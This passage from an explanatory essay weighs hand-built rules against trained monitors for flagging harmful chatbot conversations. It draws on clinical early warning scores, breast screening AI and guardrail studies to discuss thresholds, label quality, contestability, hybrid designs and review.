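The team should therefore write down its multiplier before anyone sees the harm rates. Otherwise it could justify almost any rule afterwards by picking a large enough number. It should also write down its reason for the multiplier, which may be another belief that reviewers can test. For example, if the designers chose a multiplier of three because they think vulnerable users suffer more serious harm, reviewers can check this by grading the severity of each harm in the sample.

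With 200 conversations per group, the 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from about 0 to 10 points, so the team can't be sure the belief is false. With 400 per group, it runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points.

Keeping the rule as a value means that reviewers find 100 fewer harms. Sometimes giving certain cases priority barely lowers the total. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes simulations of a programme that matches patients with donors. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient about 62% of the time. A second algorithm gave some types priority, and matched the highest-priority type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. Equal totals weren't guaranteed, even though each algorithm made the largest possible number of matches in every round, because the choice of pairs in one round affects how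 many matches are possible later. In the chatbot example, giving vulnerable users priority lowers the total more, because a review finds harm half as often when the user is vulnerable.

### Testing both on the same cases

The team should run the rule and the trained monitor on the same adjudicated sample, because a test on the old labels favours whichever monitor learned from them. Medicine has recorded outcomes for this kind of test, and the results don't consistently favour either type. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn hospital staff when a patient is getting worse, using data from 362,926 hospital stays. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to vital signs such as pulse and temperature,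 and a nurse can add them up without a computer. eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index are trained models. The table shows these three at comparable thresholds.

| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (trained) | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS (points table) | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Epic Deterioration Index (trained) | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |

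A hospital that replaced NEWS with eCART would catch almost the same number of deteriorating patients with far fewer alerts, while one that replaced it with the Epic index would catch fewer patients with more alerts. However, moving a patient to intensive care is partly a staff decision, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the patient's condition. The research team also had ties to AgileMD, which sells eCART.

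Hand-built rules need to be tested against recorded outcomes just as much as trained monitors do. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model proposed short medical checklists, with one point per item, and software kept only the items that predicted recorded outcomes. These checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71 over eight tasks, compared with 0.59 when a language model wrote them without that check. Experts might do better than a language model, but a rule can look sensible and still predict poorly.

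If no adjudicated sample exists yet, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the choice changes. For a single signal, arithmetic is enough. In the original records, 6% of conversations with vulnerable users and 8% of the others had an upheld complaint. Putting vulnerable users first finds more harms if harms to them lead to upheld complaints less than three-quarters as often as harms to other users do. The team may be confident that this condition holds long before it knows either rate.

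A team that uses a language model to adjudicate has to test that model first. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared local judges with a much stronger one. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a low or passing grade to 44% of the cases that the strong judge had rated critical or high. The two largest local judges did this about 10% of the time, and the strong judge contradicted itself in this way 4% of the time.

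### Signals, errors and change

When a few measurable signals cover the criterion, a simple rule loses little accuracy. The checklists averaged 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for decision trees, though they trailed the trees by 0.06 on two of the eight tasks. The algorithm chose the checklist items using good outcome data, so the results support short rules but not rules that ignore data. The inputs were clinical records such as test results, whereas a chatbot rule needs trained detectors for its signals and so loses much of that simplicity.

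The costs of the two kinds of error set the threshold. If a missed harm costs *M* and an unnecessary review costs *F*, a team with enough reviewers should review any conversation whose risk of harm exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a harm is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 5% probability of harm. Giving harms to vulnerable users three times the weight raises the ratio to 57 for those users and lowers their threshold to 1.7%. A trained monitor can use these thresholds only if its probabilities are accurate for the actual harm, and the probabilities from the monitor trained on complaints are not.

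False alarms matter more when the monitor acts by itself. An unnecessary NEWS alert takes up a clinician's time, and some hospitals limit that. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, they may let senior ward nurses stand down a high-score alert, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place. Nurses can also raise an alert for a patient with a low score. If a false alarm locks somebody out of an account, the case for the more precise monitor is much stronger.

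A hand-built rule is easier to update when the policy changes, but a trained monitor can more easily pick up new slang from fresh labels. A policy-conditioned guard suits a team that expects both kinds of change, if it passes the tests for whether its verdicts follow the policy.

### Decisions that people can contest

To appeal a decision, a person has to know what to dispute. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical state that licenses teenagers according to a model's prediction of who will have an accident, instead of setting a minimum driving age. A teenager who is denied a license can appeal, but learns only that the model used a broad range of data about their life, so they have nothing specific to dispute. Under a hand-built rule that counted speeding tickets, the teenager could show that the state had recorded one by mistake.

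Wang and colleagues argue that when a system uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person, it should be presumed illegitimate unless its developers can justify it. Their argument covers a monitor that predicts which users will come to harm and restricts their accounts, but not one that checks whether a reply has already broken the policy. A review queue is a milder case, since the only decision is whom a reviewer looks at first.

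### The case for the trained monitor

A trained monitor is the better choice when the labels are good and the harm appears through many weak signs. For example, "You won't have to worry about me much longer" contains no word that a keyword list would catch, and its meaning depends on what the user said before. No team can write a rule for every such sentence, but a model can learn from thousands of examples. eCART's results show how much this can help when the outcome is recorded.

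Training on good labels can also show that designers have mistaken a prejudice for a principle. Suppose a team writes that a certain kind of slang raises the risk, and calls this a commitment. Adjudication finds no more harm in conversations with the slang than in others, and a monitor trained on the adjudicated labels gives the slang almost no weight. If the team can't say whom the commitment protects, it is defending a belief about risk that the labels contradict.

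Hand-written categories have a poor record in government welfare programmes. According to a critique that Wang and colleagues summarise, the goals of eligibility rules are often vague, nobody tests whether the rules achieve them, and interest groups get their favoured categories added. Wang and colleagues reply that these problems are avoidable, because officials could test the rules, and well-designed formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning. That is true, but it helps a team that chooses a hand-built rule only if the team runs the tests.

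### The case for the rule

A hand-built rule is the better choice when people dispute the labels. More training on complaint records would only have reinforced the negative weight in the chatbot's monitor. A rule also suits rare, severe harms. If a credible threat to a named person appears in one conversation in 100,000, a training set of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case training can't teach the monitor how to handle one. The team already knows how to handle such a threat and can write that into a rule. It still needs a threat detector, but it can build one from invented examples.

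The rule is also easier to explain. Anyone can look up how NEWS assigns its points. Epic had not published the structure, parameters or training of its index, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, so a hospital that used it couldn't tell a family why a patient's score had stayed low. Practitioners also seem to value short rules. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians their checklists beside scores with unequal weights and told them to assume that both predicted equally well. In 81% of comparisons, the clinicians said they'd rather deploy the checklist. That supports a rule when accuracy is about equal, but it doesn't show how much accuracy clinicians would give up for one.

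### Combining the two

Many teams don't have to choose, because they can let a rule guarantee the criterion and use a trained model for the rest.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The rule sets a minimum and the model adds flags | The model can't cancel a flag that the rule raises | A low number of false alarms |
| The rule sets tiers and the model ranks within them | No case overtakes one in a higher tier | A good order within a tier |
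| People review disagreements | Someone sees every case on which the rule and the model differ | Anything about cases that both get wrong |
| The rule decides and the model advises | The model can't approve what the rule forbids | That anyone acts on the model's warnings |

#### A rule as a minimum

In this design, the monitor flags a conversation if either the rule or the model does. It therefore misses no more harms than the rule alone would, and its false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates. If reviewers can't read every flagged conversation, they have to read the rule's flags first, or they may miss more harms than they would with the rule alone.

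NEWS2, the 2017 version of NEWS, has a minimum of this kind, though it adds up points instead of using a trained model. A total of 5 normally triggers an urgent response. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) also requires an urgent ward response when any single vital sign scores 3, even if the total is only 3. Under the College's *Chart 4* (2017), staff must then check the patient at least hourly. The medical team reviews the case and decides whether to escalate, so the minimum ensures a doctor's attention without dictating treatment.

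Triggering a review on a single extreme vital sign may not be an efficient use of staff attention. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, calculated patients' risk over the next 24 hours at total scores of 3, 4 and 5, and concluded that the total matters more than a high score on one sign. If the single-sign trigger is meant to reflect risk, this finding counts against it. A hospital could still keep the trigger as a commitment to review every extreme reading, but should then count the extra workload as a drawback.

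#### A model that ranks within tiers

How a team builds its tiers determines how much the model can decide. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) compares three ways to rank applicants who meet several criteria. Suppose the chatbot's team ranks a credible threat above a vulnerable user, and a vulnerable user above a drug dose.

| Method | Threat only | Threat and dose | Vulnerable user and dose |
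|---|---|---|---|
| Highest criterion met | Joint first | Joint first | Third |
| Criteria compared in order | Second | First | Third |
| One point per criterion | Third | Joint first | Joint first |

Adding points puts the conversation with only a threat last, which contradicts the policy. The other two methods follow it. Ranking by the highest criterion leaves more ties, and a trained model can break them. A wrong weight in the model can then change only the order within a tier, which limits the damage. But if reviewers have time for only half of the vulnerable users, a model trained on complaints will determine which half, so the team also has to test the model within each tier.

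#### Reviewing disagreements

In Germany's breast screening programme, reviewing disagreements with a trained model has led to cancer diagnoses, although there the model disagrees with a radiologist and not with a rule. Two radiologists read each set of images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how some of them used software that tags clearly normal images and alerts radiologists if they pass images that the model rates as highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts they saw.

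Disagreements in the other direction turned up fewer cancers. Radiologists sent 8,032 sets of images for further discussion even though the model had tagged them normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. A clinic that let the model dismiss "normal" images by itself would have missed those cancers at that screening.

Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests when the software was used. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway.

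A single model can refer its own doubtful cases too. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes the design behind the German software, which uses two thresholds and sends a radiologist every case the model doesn't confidently classify as normal. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) proves that scarce reviewers should concentrate on cases just below those the model selects outright, where a check is more likely to change the result. The proof assumes the model's risk scores are accurate, so it doesn't help a team whose scores predict complaints. This approach also leaves the highest-scoring people without a human check, which is hard to defend if the decision goes against them.

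None of these designs catches a harm that both the rule and the model miss, so the team needs to review a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

#### A model that only advises

Hu and colleagues use their trained guard this way in Hermes, a system that runs AI agents. Separate permission and scope checks decide whether an agent's action goes ahead, and the guard's verdicts serve as diagnostic information. This suits irreversible actions, because a mistake by the guard can't authorise one.

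### What to record at approval

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn ideas from the theory of measurement into questions that teams answer in writing before they build a predictive tool, including whether the prediction task is legitimate at all. For a safety monitor, the record should contain:

- each criterion, marked as a value or a belief, with any multiplier, the reason for it and the finding that would make the team withdraw it
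- what each label records, who assigned it, and how often it misses harm in each group
- how the team drew the adjudicated sample, and the results for the chosen monitor *and* the rejected one, with their uncertainty
- the threshold, the number of reviews available, and the assumed costs of misses and false alarms
- the version of every model, prompt, detector and policy text
- what the approval doesn't cover, such as other languages or products
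- who can suspend the monitor, and when the next review is due.

Severe failures need to be reported separately, because an average can hide them. When Gautam and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter chatbots for Norwegian public services, Borealis had fewer critical failures than Gemma overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but its rate was 3.8 points higher on language scenarios. The researchers also treat any change of judge, scenarios or settings as creating a new measuring instrument, whose scores a team can't compare directly with the old ones. The same approach suits a monitor, so if the team replaces a detector, the old approval no longer covers the new combination.

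### What should reopen the decision

Some mistakes can be fixed without reconsidering the choice between a rule and a monitor. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a system for checking contracts against an organisation's policies, in which the reviewer locates the fault before changing anything. In one case the fault was in a question about whether information had to be marked confidential, because the words "at the time of disclosure" added a condition nobody had intended. In other cases the fault can be in how the rules combine. When the finding for one contract depended on context, the team recorded an exception for that contract alone, because changing the rule might have made it too narrow for later contracts.

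*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar routine for AI agents. Developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified interactions from live use. They may expand the list of permitted tasks if the guardrail blocked a legitimate request, or add a new kind of attack to the blocklist, but the system doesn't turn every observation into a new rule.

A team should reconsider its choice when one of the answers behind it changes. For the chatbot's team, that could mean a new adjudicated sample on which the rejected monitor does better, a source of better labels, a new policy, or a new counselling service that changes who comes to harm. The team can also set a numerical threshold for reconsidering a value judgement. If harm to a vulnerable user counts three times as much as harm to another user, and the harm rate among other users is 10%, putting vulnerable users first stops being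 the better choice once their own harm rate falls below 3.3%. The team can record that threshold when it approves the rule.

A review on a fixed date catches changes that nobody noticed. The Royal College of Physicians' *Executive summary* (2017) for NEWS2 set a review date of 2022. Approval also doesn't have to wait until every question is answered. NHS England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, although *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* reports that England's clinical guidance body has identified a need for further evaluation. A safety team in that position should record the open questions and who has to answer them by the review date.
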